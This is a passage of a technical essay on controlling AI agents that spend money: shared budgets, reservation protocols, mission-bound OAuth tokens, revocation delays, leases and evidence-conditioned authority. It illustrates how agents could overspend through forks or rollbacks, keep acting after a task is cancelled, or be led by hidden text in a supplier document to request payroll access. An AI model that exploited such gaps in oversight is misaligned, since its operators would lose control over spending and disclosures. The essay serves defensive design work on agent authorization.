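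A fixed split can also leave money unused. Suppose one sub-agent spends $600 of its $900 and the other spends $500. They have $300 and $400 left, so neither can order a $500 sample, although $700 remains in total. If ten sub-agents had $180 each, none could buy a $200 sample. Sub-agents that draw on one shared balance can use all of the $1,800, but each has to reach the shared record before every order.

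A run cannot have both advantages when communication can fail. Suppose the shared balance is enough for one more order, and the two sub-agents lose contact with each other and with the record. Neither can tell whether the other has just placed an order. The run can overspend if both may go ahead, but the money goes unused if both must wait. Zhu and Wang prove a general version of this argument and conclude that, during an outage, an agent can safely spend only money that was already reserved for it alone. A company can combine the two approaches by giving each sub-agent enough for one or two orders and keeping the rest in the shared balance.

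### Reserving money for an order

Even an exclusive balance can go wrong if the final price is uncertain or the reply takes time. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore separates the money for an order from the rest before the order leaves. Suppose a sub-agent wants a $400 sample and shipping could add up to $50:

1. The system works out the maximum charge, $450.
2. In one indivisible step, it moves $450 from "available" to "reserved" and records which order the money is for.
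3. Before sending the order, it marks the $450 as uncertain, because from this moment the purchase may have happened.
4. A signed receipt arrives for $420. The system records $420 as spent and returns $30 to the sub-agent's balance.

At every moment each dollar is in exactly one of six places:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + forfeited = issued

Money is "in transit" while one agent is transferring it to another, and neither may spend it. It is "forfeited" if nobody can ever find out what happened to an order. If the run has spent $3,200 when this order goes out, the accounts show $3,200 spent, $450 uncertain and $1,350 available, for a total of $5,000.

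The step before sending matters if the system crashes. After a restart, the system can return the money if the records show that the order could not yet have left. If the order may have left, the money stays where it is. If the sub-agent was unsure and sent the order again, the gateway would recognise its identifier and return the first result instead of buying a second sample. Such identifiers are common in payment systems, but they don't replace the accounts, because two orders with different identifiers could still draw on the same $450.

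### When the reply never comes

Zhu and Wang built the protocol around a failure that correct allocation doesn't prevent. A coordinator is allowed two paid requests and gives one to each of two workers. Worker B uses its request. Worker A sends its request, but the reply gets lost. After a while the coordinator reasonably assumes that A has failed and gives A's allowance to B, which spends it. Then A's request goes through, so the workers have made three payments when only two were allowed.

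If each purchasing sub-agent had $500, the same sequence would spend $1,500 from a $1,000 budget. Waiting longer before the refund makes this overspending less likely but can't rule it out, because however long the coordinator waits, it can't distinguish an order that never arrived from one whose confirmation is late. The protocol therefore never releases money just because time has passed.

It does so only with evidence. If the order went through, a signed receipt is enough. If it didn't, the gateway has to prove both that it never accepted the order and that it never will. The protocol uses an *epoch* for this, which is a version number for the authority in force. After the gateway moves to a higher epoch, it rejects any new order with the old number. Raising the epoch is not enough by itself, because it can't recall an order that the gateway has already accepted. Without either kind of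 evidence, the money stays charged to the uncertain order, or the company writes it off.

Four conditions have to hold together, and Zhu and Wang give a small counterexample for each:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each dollar has one holder | Both sub-agents reserve the same $500 and each buys a sample |
| One reservation covers one purchase | The gateway buys the sample twice, and the accounts show one purchase |
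| The receipt gives the full charge | A $500 purchase goes into the accounts as $0 |
| The gateway rejects old epochs before anyone reuses the money | A delayed order goes through after its $500 has paid for another |

If they do hold, the protocol guarantees that:

confirmed charges + maximum charges of uncertain orders ≤ *B*

This bound covers real purchases as well as entries in the accounts, but it depends on nine assumptions. The most demanding is that the agent can buy things only through the gateway. A sub-agent with a company credit card number in its notes would invalidate the bound. The records must also survive crashes, the gateway must enforce the maximum charge, and whoever signs the receipts must be truthful.

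Many suppliers won't meet these requirements, and Zhu and Wang distinguish three cases. A supplier with a modern ordering system can recognise a repeated order and report its status, which supports the full guarantee. If a supplier issues receipts but can't recognise repeats, some orders will stay unresolved, and the company may have to write off the money. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the accounts will be internally consistent but may not match the bill.

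Sub-agents can also pass work to the same third agent. Suppose both ask it to choose the winning supplier, and each mentions the same remaining $900. If the third agent adds the two figures, it calculates its budget as $1,800. The protocol allows agents to combine budgets only if no dollar appears in both, and it removes the money from the old holders in the same step.

Zhu and Wang used two programs to search for sequences of events that would break the design's rules. They also ran two processes on a shared database and made them crash at chosen moments. The budget held in every sequence they tried, including those with repeated messages and late completions. The tests also caught deliberately faulty versions of the protocol, including one that refunded money after a timeout. This is reasonable evidence that the rules are consistent, but the searches covered only a limited number of steps,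 and nobody has reported using the protocol in production. The design may also be inconvenient, because a sub-agent that has lost its connection and spent its own money may have to wait indefinitely.

Much of this machinery would be excessive for ten sample orders a week, because an employee could phone the supplier about the one order whose confirmation went missing. The machinery becomes more useful when thousands of sub-agents make small purchases from many services, because then nobody can look into each uncertain payment.

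### Forks and rollbacks

Copying an agent can also copy its budget. In a second paper, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider agents that edit their own code and replace themselves with new versions. Suppose the rule is that a successor inherits its predecessor's grant. If an agent with a grant of 100 units produces two successors, each complies with the rule, but together they can spend 200 units. If each of them also produces two successors, the next generation can spend 400.

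In this solution, a fork divides the predecessor's unspent budget among its successors. If the predecessor has used 40 of its 100 units, the successors share at most 60. The system switches off the predecessor and activates the successors in one indivisible step, because a crash between separate steps could leave both the predecessor and the successors able to spend.

Restoring an agent from an earlier copy creates a similar risk, and it affects ordinary agents too. Suppose the purchasing agent malfunctions on Wednesday and an engineer restores it from a copy made on Monday morning. If the balance is part of that copy, the agent has $5,000 again, although the company has already spent $3,200. Zhu and Wang treat the restored agent as a new generation. It may reuse the old code, but it needs a new authorization and does not get back the budget already spent. The gateway should therefore keep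 the purchasing agent's balance in its own records, not in the agent's memory.

They tested 32 decisions, such as whether to allow a fork or a spending request, on two separate implementations. All 64 results matched the expected ones. An independent checker also rejected all 28 records that they had deliberately corrupted. Like the tests of the spending protocol, these tests come from the designers, and they show that the software follows its rules in the cases the designers chose.

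### Work that isn't worth the money

One objection to budgets is that they don't show whether the work is still worth doing, and more exact accounting doesn't solve this problem. After the cancellation, two sub-agents with $900 each could keep buying samples, with a reservation and receipt for every order.

The budget can limit the cost of being wrong, in this case to $1,800. If the manager had released the money in $1,000 portions, the run would have been on its fourth by then and could have wasted at most $800 before asking her for more. But she would have had to answer three extra requests by Wednesday, and a company that does this for every agent would be using its managers' time to save money on samples.

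### Keeping enough to finish

Another objection is that an agent can spend its whole budget and leave nothing usable. Suppose the purchasing agent also has $50 for computing. It reads catalogues and compares quotes until it has spent all $50, then stops before writing anything down. It has respected its limit, but the company has paid $50 for nothing. Tripathi and colleagues count this as a failure of governance and not just an expensive run, especially when nobody is watching who could have told the agent to write up its findings.

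Their answer is to hold back enough of the budget to produce a usable result. An ordinary step may go ahead only if:

spent so far + cost of this step + cost of saving a result afterwards ≤ *B*

If a short report on the suppliers would cost at most $5, the agent can research until it has spent $45 of its $50 budget. At $44.50, it can still run a 50-cent search, because the money already spent, the search and the report add up to exactly $50. After that it can only write the report. The estimated cost of the report has to account for what the search would add. If the search would return 40 new quotes and raise the cost of the report to $7, the total would be $52, and the agent should write the report first.

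Tripathi and colleagues prove that under this rule open-ended research can't use up the reserve. The proof assumes that the cost estimates are never too low and that some way of producing a result remains available. If both hold, the agent will have enough budget left to try to produce a result, but the attempt could still fail, for instance because the storage system is down.

Often nobody knows what a report will cost, so they also offer a version with two thresholds. With thresholds at 50% and 80% of a $50 budget, the agent could research freely until it had spent $25. From $25 to $40, if it had saved nothing yet, the system would redirect it towards producing a draft. Above $40, it could only write one. To count, the saved result has to be durable and substantial, follow the expected format, identify its sources, and let someone resume the work without paying for it all again.

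Once a valid result exists, this version lets the agent continue until the budget is gone. A rough list of suppliers from Monday would still satisfy the requirement on Thursday, even if the agent had since ruled out half the suppliers. The company could fix this weakness by requiring a new draft after every $10 of spending.

In Tripathi and colleagues' own evaluation, their full system eliminated runs that used up their budget and produced nothing. It completed 86.9% of tasks and intervened in 94.8% of policy violations. These percentages measure the combined effect of all the system's rules, not how much the reserve contributed or how much research it left unfinished.

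The purchasing agent should also keep some of its computing budget for closing down the work. But if the agent and both sub-agents each hold back $5, then $15 of the $50 is unavailable for research. With nine sub-agents, the reserves would take the whole budget.

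## Binding tokens to an approved task that can end

A budget limits how much a pointless run can waste, but after the cancellation the purchasing agent still has $1,800 and working credentials. OAuth has no record of the task, so to end the run at 14:00 on Wednesday, the company needs to add one that somebody can deactivate and make the tokens valid only while it is active.

McGuinness (2026) proposes storing the approved task, along with its limits and current state, as a separate object called a *mission*. The proposal, *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth.

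### Six records of one run

Suppose somebody revokes the purchasing agent's mission at 14:00. Five minutes later, the company has at least six records that describe the run:

| Record | Content at 14:05 |
|---|---|
| Session | The agent's software is running and logged in |
| Access token | Valid until 14:50 for sample orders of up to $500 |
| Consent record | The manager agreed on Monday |
| Workflow state | Two quotes outstanding, one $400 order due at 15:00 |
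| The agent's plan | Test the new sample, then compare the finalists |
| Mission | Revoked at 14:00 |

All six are correct, but only the mission shows that the run is over. A session can outlast its task, or end early if a server restarts. A consent record proves that the manager approved something, but it doesn't govern the work that followed. Workflow state lets software resume after a crash, so it would also help the agent resume cancelled work. The plan grants no authority, so an agent that plans to buy 20 more samples doesn't gain the right to buy them.

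The closest existing object is the *grant* in the OpenID Foundation's grant management specification. A grant records what a user consented to, and she can revoke it. McGuinness notes that a grant contains no task and doesn't control whether the server may issue more tokens.

Some proposals put a related idea, the *mandate*, in a credential. Sato (2026), in *The Mandate JWT (MJWT) for Agentic AI Systems*, defines a credential that ties an agent's authority to a particular resource, person and mission. A server can read it without contacting anyone, but its contents are fixed, like those of any token, so a separate record still has to show whether the task has ended.

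### From a description to a token

For the purchasing agent, McGuinness's design would work like this:

1. The agent describes the task in a *mission intent*. This must include a goal in ordinary language, the services the agent needs and an expiry time, here Friday at 18:00. It may also propose specific permissions. The agent sends the intent straight to the authorization server, because someone could tamper with it on the way through the manager's browser.
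2. The server treats the intent as an untrusted proposal and applies the company's policy to it. The result is an *authority set*, a list of resources, permitted actions and constraints. The agent may read catalogues, place sample orders of up to $500 each, and cancel orders.
3. The manager signs in and approves. The server has to show her the authority set itself. A screen that said only "Find a new supplier" would not comply.
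4. The server computes a hash of the intent and another of the authority set, and records the mission as active.
5. The server issues access tokens. Each contains all or part of the approved authority, the mission's identifier and issuer, and the hash of the authority set.
6. Before it issues or refreshes any later token, the server checks that the mission is still active.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different one:

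intent hash = SHA-256(type, issuer, mission intent)

authority hash = SHA-256(type, issuer, authority set)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The type keeps anyone from passing off one kind of object's fingerprint as the other's, and the issuer ties the fingerprint to one server. If somebody changed $500 to $5,000 in the stored record, an auditor could recompute the hash and detect the change. But the hashes can't show that the authority suited the goal. If the server had given the agent permission to sign supply contracts and the manager had overlooked it, both hashes would still match.

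A mission has three states, *active*, *revoked* and *expired*, and revocation and expiry are both permanent. The server checks the state and issues the token in one indivisible step, so a refresh request fails even if it arrives just after the mission is revoked. No token from this server may outlast the mission. If the mission expires at 18:00 on Friday, a token issued at 17:30 that day lasts 30 minutes instead of the usual 60.

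The two sub-agents receive narrower tokens under the same mission, and the server issues these only for permissions that the approved authority set marks as delegable. One revocation therefore stops the server from issuing further tokens to any of the three agents. The company no longer has to find every authorization separately, if one server issued them all. The draft can limit the length of a delegation chain, but this doesn't limit how many sub-agents one agent can have. To limit that number, the company has to restrict who may receive delegated authority.

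The draft doesn't cover the $5,000 total. Its standard money constraint applies to each action separately, as the $500 limit does. The draft also allows a cap on how many times the server issues tokens under a mission. Like a limit on role activations, this cap is a poor substitute for a spending limit, because the agent can place any number of orders with each token. McGuinness leaves cumulative limits to an experimental companion draft on metering.

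### Revoked at 14:00, working until 14:50

The agent received its current token at 13:50. A gateway or supplier that checks only the token will accept it until 14:50, although the mission ended at 14:00. The general bound is:

actions after revocation ≤ actions per minute × minutes left on the token

At ten actions a minute, the agent could take up to 500 more. Most would probably be catalogue searches, and a separate spending total would still limit the orders to $1,800. But the agent could also send the part's drawings to another firm at 14:20, and the spending total would not prevent that.

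At 14:50 the agent requests a new token, and the server refuses. Every 60-minute token issued before the revocation has expired by 15:00, so the queued $400 order fails if it needs the agent's token. Revoking the mission doesn't stop the order if the ordering system has already accepted it and needs no further credential.

The company can shorten the delay in several ways, each with its own price:

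| Control | Possible after revocation | Added work | If the authorization server is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | Up to 500 actions | None | Most agents continue for a while |
| Five-minute tokens | Up to 50 actions | 288 refreshes a day instead of 24 | Every agent stops within five minutes |
| Introspection before every action | Almost nothing | 14,400 queries a day | Every agent stops at once |
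| Pushed revocation signals | A few seconds' work, or up to 500 actions if the signal gets lost | One message per revocation | Agents continue, but no new revocations arrive |
| Live check before orders only | Almost no orders, up to 500 other actions | About ten queries a week | Orders wait, and other work continues |

The last two rows assume 60-minute tokens. Agents with shorter-lived tokens depend more on the authorization server. In a ten-minute outage, an agent with 60-minute tokens has about a one in six chance of needing a new one, while an agent with five-minute tokens is certain to need one.

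Introspection, in which a gateway queries the authorization server about a token, is optional in McGuinness's draft. The server reports the token as active only if both the token and its mission are active. It also returns the mission's state, so the gateway can distinguish a finished task from a bad token. If the gateway sent a query for each of 14,400 actions a day and each query took 50 milliseconds, the queries would add 12 minutes of waiting a day. Reusing each answer for a minute would reduce the queries to 1,440 a day, but would let about ten more actions through after a revocation.

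With pushed signals, the authorization server notifies the gateway and the suppliers when a mission ends. This adds no delay to ordinary requests. But a signal can get lost, so the server should also send regular messages confirming that the connection works. The base draft does not include pushed signals, but McGuinness describes them in a companion document.

A live check before orders adds the least overhead, but it depends on the company knowing which actions are serious. For example, it would miss an agent sending a drawing, which nobody can take back. McGuinness's example uses this approach for an agent that reconciles invoices. The agent can read invoices with its token alone, but if the company runs the optional enforcement layer, posting an adjustment also requires a fresh decision based on the mission's current state.

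A person could do the check instead. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (joedecock, 2026), a post for the software company Duende, describes an early draft for cases such as an agent about to make a $5,000 wire transfer with a token that already permits it. A person might notice that the reason for a payment no longer applies, but may take hours to answer.

For the purchasing agent, the best combination seems to be five-minute tokens and a live check before orders and disclosures. The agent could still take up to 50 minor actions after a revocation, but the live checks would protect the company's money and drawings and add only a few queries a week.

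Revocation also ends the agent's permission to cancel orders, so after 14:50 it can't withdraw the $400 order. The company can't solve this with an extra "closing down" state, because the draft lets the server issue tokens only while a mission is active. But the draft allows an agent to hold several missions, so on Monday the manager could approve a second one that permits only cancellations and lasts a little longer than the first.

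### Endings triggered by events

Token expiry works when somebody knows in advance when the task will end. In McGuinness's *From Passports to Power of Attorney*, a finance chief lets an agent read confidential data from before a stock market listing so that it can prepare a board presentation. The board approves the draft at 14:00. At 14:05 the task is finished, but the access token is still valid, the agent still has permission to read the data, and the monitoring systems have detected nothing unusual.

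McGuinness calls this a breach, which is too strong a word if the agent simply stops. The scenario is also invented, but it shows why better detection of suspicious behaviour wouldn't help, since the agent has done nothing suspicious.

The OAuth draft doesn't detect such events either. An intent can list criteria for success, such as "one supplier meets the specification", but these are only for the manager and auditors to read. The server isn't allowed to use them to grant or withhold authority. If the agent finds a supplier on Tuesday, its mission stays active until Friday unless somebody revokes it. Every business event therefore has to lead to an explicit revocation.

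The draft requires a way for the person a mission serves, the person who approved it, and an administrator to each revoke it. The director who cancelled the programme may be none of these, and may not know that the mission exists. The company could solve this by linking its project database to the authorization server. When a programme's status changed to "cancelled", a script with an administrator's rights would revoke every mission connected with that programme. This works only if somebody records on Monday which programme the purchasing mission belongs to.

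Ending a mission only removes authority, so the company can safely let more people end one than approve one. The director should probably be able to end this mission without being able to start another. The agent could also report that it had found a supplier, although the company shouldn't rely on an agent to end its own run. But an incorrect report can stop useful work, and in the base draft nobody can reactivate a revoked mission. McGuinness's companion draft on mission status adds a *suspended* state, so the database could suspend the mission when the programme came under review, and the manager could later resume or end it.

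The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* likewise treats a person's ability to revoke or redirect an action at the moment of execution as a basic governance concern rather than an unusual case. That ability helps little unless the person with the relevant knowledge can use it.

Sometimes no system records the event. Suppose the director announces the cancellation in a meeting at 14:00 on Wednesday and an assistant updates the database at 9:00 on Thursday. For 19 hours the mission remains active, and every live check correctly returns that status. Faster signals wouldn't help, because there is nothing to send. If nobody ever updates the database, the mission lasts until Friday at 18:00. A shorter expiry would limit the damage, but somebody would have to confirm more often that the company still needed the part.

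### Why a wider task needs new approval

A mission's authority can shrink after approval but never grow. The server issues a token only if:

mission = active and requested authority ⊆ approved authority set

The comparison covers resources, actions and constraints. If the approved limit is $500 per order, a sub-agent's token could have a limit of $300, but not $600. It couldn't omit the limit either, because the server treats a missing constraint as the loosest possible one. A later end date also needs new approval.

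Without this rule, the manager's approval on Monday would cover whatever the software added by Wednesday. The rule also limits what an attacker can achieve. A supplier's document might contain hidden text that makes the agent request access to the payroll system, but the server would refuse because payroll isn't in the approved set. The agent could still misuse the authority it has, for instance by sending a drawing to the wrong firm.

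The rule could be inconvenient for an agent that looks for new suppliers, because every resource in the authority set has to appear in the intent, and on Monday nobody knows which suppliers the agent will find. Ordering directly from suppliers' servers could require another approval for each new supplier. The company can avoid this by routing all orders through its own gateway, which is then the only ordering resource, and the $500 limit can apply to any supplier. McGuinness recommends constraints of this kind for open-ended tasks whose details nobody can list in advance.

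When the manager wants to widen the task, she approves a new mission or a successor to the old one. Suppose she raises the spending limit to $10,000 on Wednesday morning because the current supplier is closing. Whoever tracks spending should carry the $3,200 already spent over to the successor. Otherwise the run could spend $13,200 in total.

### Purposes and vague descriptions

A mission doesn't establish whether an action serves the task. If the agent misreads the specification and orders a $300 sample of the wrong part, the order still goes through because it is within the approved authority and the mission is active. McGuinness acknowledges this and explicitly excludes judging purpose from the draft.

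As a remedy, McGuinness proposes an optional further layer in *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*, which checks whether an agent may take a consequential action when it tries to. This would catch an order placed after revocation, or one whose details break a constraint. It probably wouldn't catch an order for the wrong part unless somebody had written a constraint describing the right one. McGuinness leaves verifying an agent's reasoning outside the scope of both layers.

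A mission can also be too broad. If the manager asked the agent to "handle purchasing this week", the server might permit every action in the ordering system, and the mission's hash would protect that broad authority as reliably as a narrow one. In *The Mission Shaping Problem*, McGuinness replies that this difficulty exists anyway, because many current systems give an agent broad scopes and leave it to infer its own boundaries from context. An explicit step for defining the mission at least lets somebody inspect the result.

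The OAuth draft includes some protection. If the agent proposes specific permissions, the server may only narrow them, and the same proposal under the same policy must always give the same result. A server that generates permissions from free text, perhaps with a language model, can't guarantee this, and McGuinness advises against it where different companies' systems have to agree. If a permission covers a family of actions, the consent screen must also show its full breadth.

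None of this helps if the manager doesn't read the screen. The draft recommends a separate mission for each task, which keeps missions narrow but increases the number of approvals. A manager with 20 agents that each start two tasks a week would get 40 approval requests a week, and South's warning about people who approve by reflex would apply to her too. McGuinness also concedes in *Open World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* that an agent faces a harder problem when it must turn an approved task into suitable requests to unfamiliar tools and organisations.

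### Outages and other organisations

If the mission record is unavailable, the authorization server can't safely issue tokens. This changes little for a company that keeps missions on its existing authorization server, because its agents already depend on that server for refreshes. The delay before a revocation takes effect also helps during an outage, because tokens that outlive a cancelled mission by 50 minutes also keep useful runs going through a 50-minute outage.

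In *Why a Mission Authority Server*, McGuinness also proposes a separate server that would hold each mission's state and determine which authorization servers and other systems may issue credentials under that mission. The company could then end a task across all of them with one revocation, but an outage could also affect all of them, and a compromise would be worse. The OAuth draft relies on the server to derive suitable authority, and the recorded policy version mainly helps an auditor find a mistake afterwards.

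Authority becomes harder to end when it crosses into other organisations. Suppose the purchasing agent's two suppliers each run their own authorization server. Under a companion draft, a supplier's server could recognise the manufacturer's mission and issue its own tokens for it. But the manufacturer's server can't see or count those tokens, and the supplier's server isn't allowed to report the mission's state, because only the server that created the mission may do that. If the supplier passed part of the work to a warehouse company with its own server, the mission would cross a second boundary, a case McGuinness leaves to future work.

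Both suppliers would also receive the same mission identifier. If they compared records, they could discover that they were competing for the same contract. McGuinness accepts this because a shared identifier lets an auditor connect all the activity under one approval.

A sub-agent with narrower authority is not always easier to control. McGuinness points out in *Mission Shaping Is Not Enough* that it may run on a system with poorer monitoring and less reliable records, and suggests giving it a smaller budget or less autonomy. This seems sensible, but the manufacturer would need to know how well a supplier monitors its agents, and the supplier may not want to share that information.

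### Competing proposals

McGuinness's draft builds on *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft by contributors from several companies, which includes the idea of an agent's mission but leaves open how to turn it into authority. Several other drafts try to do more with existing OAuth features. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) adds the task's context and limits to tokens. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) adds no new token fields and leaves budgets and event streams to whoever runs the system. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines existing extensions for consent, policy and delegation across organisations. These approaches may be easier to adopt, but a task description inside a token can't change when the task ends.

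*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that an agent request all the scopes for a workflow at once. The manager would see one consent screen instead of several. But the agent would hold all that access from the start, and combining the scopes doesn't by itself record when the workflow is over. *Registration Lifecycle and Continuous Signalling for OAuth Clients* (Canning, 2026) proposes a lifecycle with signals for changes of state, but the lifecycle is the client's, not the task's. Disabling the purchasing agent as a client would end all its other work along with its search for this part.

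The main alternative is a mission layer for AAuth, a new authorization protocol, described in *AAuth Mission* (2026) by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. The agent proposes what it intends to do, a *Mission Authority* approves the proposal and may add to it, and the mission is considered in every later authorization. In McGuinness's basic design, by contrast, a supplier can decide from the token alone. Hardt's approach gives more chances to notice that a request no longer fits the task, but it depends more on the Mission Authority's availability and judgement. A later version, Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* (2026), treats agent governance as a separate layer that can be used with any of four ways to access a resource.

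In *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, McGuinness recalls judging AAuth a better fresh start for agents than OAuth, except that it lacked a clear place for lasting authority over a task. The protocol has since added one. The drawback is that suppliers would have to support a new protocol. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Hardt reported three deployments in June 2026 and four on the way.

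McGuinness's OAuth draft is also far from a standard. It is an individual submission dated 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. No second version seems to have appeared by early September, and there is no sign that the OAuth working group has adopted the draft. At the group's June meeting, one member reported counting 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, and the chair said that the group's existing documents would take priority. The slides listed for the IETF's July meeting include the gap analysis by Chen and colleagues and the draft on confirming transactions, but none names McGuinness's draft. A charter proposed to the IETF in May would add authorization for automated agents to the group's programme, which might improve the draft's prospects.

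A company could build the basic version for its own systems now, since that part relies on published standards. Most of the companion documents are less advanced. For metering, runtime checks, signals, suspension and use across organisations, the July draft refers readers to McGuinness's own website rather than to numbered IETF drafts. The purchasing agent would need at least the metering to enforce its $5,000 limit, and both suppliers would have to support the cross-organisation part before one revocation could reach them.

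## Renewing authority only while current evidence supports it

A mission ends early only if somebody revokes it. A *lease*, by contrast, is authority that lapses at a set time unless a person or program renews it, so the run ends if nobody does anything.

### Authority that lapses

Gray and Cheriton proposed the idea in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep their own copies of files from a shared server. The server grants a computer a lease on a file, and nobody may change the file without that computer's consent until the lease runs out. If the computer crashes or the network fails, the server can wait for the lease to run out and then make the change, without finding out which happened. A failure therefore delays the change but doesn't leave any computer relying on an out-of-date copy.

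A company can end an agent's authority by letting its lease expire, without having to reach the agent, its sub-agents or anyone else. The enforcement points stop accepting the lease when its time is up. They need accurate clocks, because a gateway whose clock is ten minutes slow will accept the lease for ten minutes too long.

The purchasing agent can refresh its 60-minute access tokens without anyone checking whether the company still needs the part, so the tokens only resemble leases. A renewal requirement can end a run only if renewal depends on a condition that stops being true when the run should end.

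*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a form of renewal for agents that work unattended in repeated cycles. The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which sets the agent's widest permitted scope, its schedule and a final expiry date. The standing delegation doesn't authorize any action by itself, but at the start of each cycle the system uses it to issue a short-lived delegation for that cycle's task, tied to the latest version of the owner's rules.

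If the manager tightened her rules on Tuesday night, Wednesday's delegation would automatically follow them. But if she changed nothing, the system would keep issuing delegations after the cancellation, because it checks whether the rules are current, not whether anyone still needs the part. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for their system but have not yet reported results.

### How long a lease should last

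Suppose the purchasing agent's first lease starts at 9:00 on Monday, and that renewal fails once the company has cancelled the programme:

| Lease length | Renewals by Friday, 18:00 | Authority ends | The $400 order due at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 209 | Wednesday, 14:30 | Blocked |
| 4 hours | 26 | Wednesday, 17:00 | Goes out |
| 24 hours | 4 | Thursday, 9:00 | Goes out |
| Whole task | None | Friday, 18:00 | Goes out |

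A shorter lease limits how long a pointless run can continue, but it requires more renewals. Let *T* be the length of the lease in hours, *k* the cost of one renewal, *q* the chance per hour that the task loses its purpose, and *w* the hourly cost of continuing after that. On average, half a lease remains when the purpose disappears. If *q* is small, the two costs together are roughly:

cost per hour = *k*/*T* + *qwT*/2

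This is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/(*qw*)).

If each renewal costs $5 of the manager's time, a pointless run wastes $20 an hour, and the task has a 1% chance per day of losing its purpose, the best lease lasts about 35 hours. If software can renew the lease by looking up the programme's status for a tenth of a cent, the best length falls to about 29 minutes. The company could therefore check the database every half hour and ask the manager every day or two.

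The formula leaves out the harm from stopping a useful run. If the manager is on a flight when the lease comes up for renewal, the search stops even though the company still needs a supplier. For sample orders this means a delay of a few hours, but an agent that controls a factory's cooling would need a backup person or a safe state to fall back on. The formula also holds only if whoever renews the lease always notices when the run no longer has a purpose.

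### Evidence that no longer applies

A renewal is only as good as the evidence behind it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes *valid* evidence, which is genuine and in date, from *applicable* evidence, whose assumptions hold under present conditions. Only evidence that meets both tests counts:

eligible evidence = all *e* such that valid(*e*) and applicable(*e*, conditions now)

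On Monday the manufacturer's production plan shows that it needs 480 units of the part. After the programme is cancelled, the plan is still valid, because it is genuine, correctly signed and unexpired. But it no longer applies, because it was based on the programme going ahead.

In Shajari's design, eligible evidence supports *claims*, such as "the company needs this part". A policy then uses the supported claims to determine the agent's authority, which can never exceed a ceiling the user has set. The manufacturer's policy could let the agent order samples while the claim has support, and restrict it to cancelling orders when the claim doesn't.

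The design builds on usage control and adds a record of why the agent has its present authority. If the evidence behind a claim stops applying, the system can work out which permissions depended on that claim when conditions change, rather than waiting for a lease to run out. A company would still want leases as a backup, because the old authority stays in place if the system never observes the change.

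Shajari's main example is a trading agent. Its evaluation showed that it could trade safely on its own when prices were fairly steady and buyers and sellers were plentiful. Then a severe disruption hits the market. The agent's model, tools and credentials haven't changed, but the evaluation no longer applies, so the system reduces the agent's authority, for instance from live trading to proposing small simulated orders that need a person's approval.

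An order may already be waiting in a queue when this happens. Suppose the agent received approval for it under epoch 41, where the epoch is the version number of the agent's authority. The system then lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to epoch 42, without anyone editing the policy or revoking anything by hand. The enforcement point rejects the order because its epoch no longer matches, and the agent can try again only with a new approval under epoch 42. In the same way, the gateway could reject the purchasing agent's $400 order at 15:00 on Wednesday if it compares epochs when the order leaves the queue and not just when it enters.

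### Tests on a simulated broker

The order under epoch 41 is an illustration. Shajari's test used epochs 1 and 2 and had no queue. After the change to epoch 2, a gateway received an order approved under epoch 1 and rejected it before it reached a simulated broker.

In another test, the market moved from the conditions covered by the evaluation to unfamiliar ones and back. At first the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, below its ceiling of $30,000. In the unfamiliar market it could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000. It regained its authority under epoch 3 when normal conditions returned. As a control, Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard, which correctly had no effect on the agent's authority.

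Shajari also applied two policies to the same evidence. When the market changed, a cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one set it at $5,000 and let live trading continue. So someone has to decide how much risk to accept when the evidence weakens, because evidence alone doesn't determine how much authority an agent should have.

These tests show only that the program follows its own rules. Shajari designed the framework, wrote the program and chose the tests, and has patent applications pending in this area. The tests fed each change directly to the system, so they don't measure how quickly it would detect a real change. They also cover only trading, and Shajari doesn't claim that the results extend to other domains or to a real broker, which might accept an order just after the last check.

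Using one epoch for all of an agent's authority could be inconvenient. If the manufacturer withdrew the purchasing agent's permission to send drawings, the $400 order would need a new approval too, although nothing about buying samples had changed. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly planting bad news, since each reduction in authority would invalidate everything in the queue. Shajari suggests requiring corroboration for ambiguous evidence, but hasn't tested this.

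### Which changes a grant survives

The agent itself can also change during a run. It may save new instructions in its memory, gain a tool or start using a different model, while its authority still rests on what the manager approved on Monday. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call this problem *authorization continuity*. They ask which changes should leave a grant in force, how much authority should be active afterwards, and what limit should stay fixed whatever the evidence.

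Their grant contains a ceiling *B*, an initial amount of active authority within it, and a *transition envelope*, which lists the kinds of change that the grant survives. They describe six kinds:

| Kind of change | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Control | The company moves the agent to another model |
| Capability | The agent gains access to a payment service |
| Delegation | The agent creates a third sub-agent |
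| Phase of the task | The agent moves from ordering samples to negotiating a contract |
| Trusted content | The agent saves a supplier's document as a standing instruction |
| Enforcement | Somebody weakens the gateway's approval rules |

If a change isn't in the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is within the ceiling. Suppose the manager's grant doesn't cover a change of model. If the company switches models on Tuesday, the agent can't place even a $300 order until she approves a new grant.

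The envelope has to be specific enough that important changes suspend the run, but not so specific that the agent stops constantly. If the company tied the grant to an exact copy of the agent, every new note in the agent's memory would suspend the run. If it tied the grant only to the list of tools, the run would continue even when the agent moved to a new phase of work. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that finishes testing and starts publishing its changes. Its model and tools are the same, but its next action affects other people.

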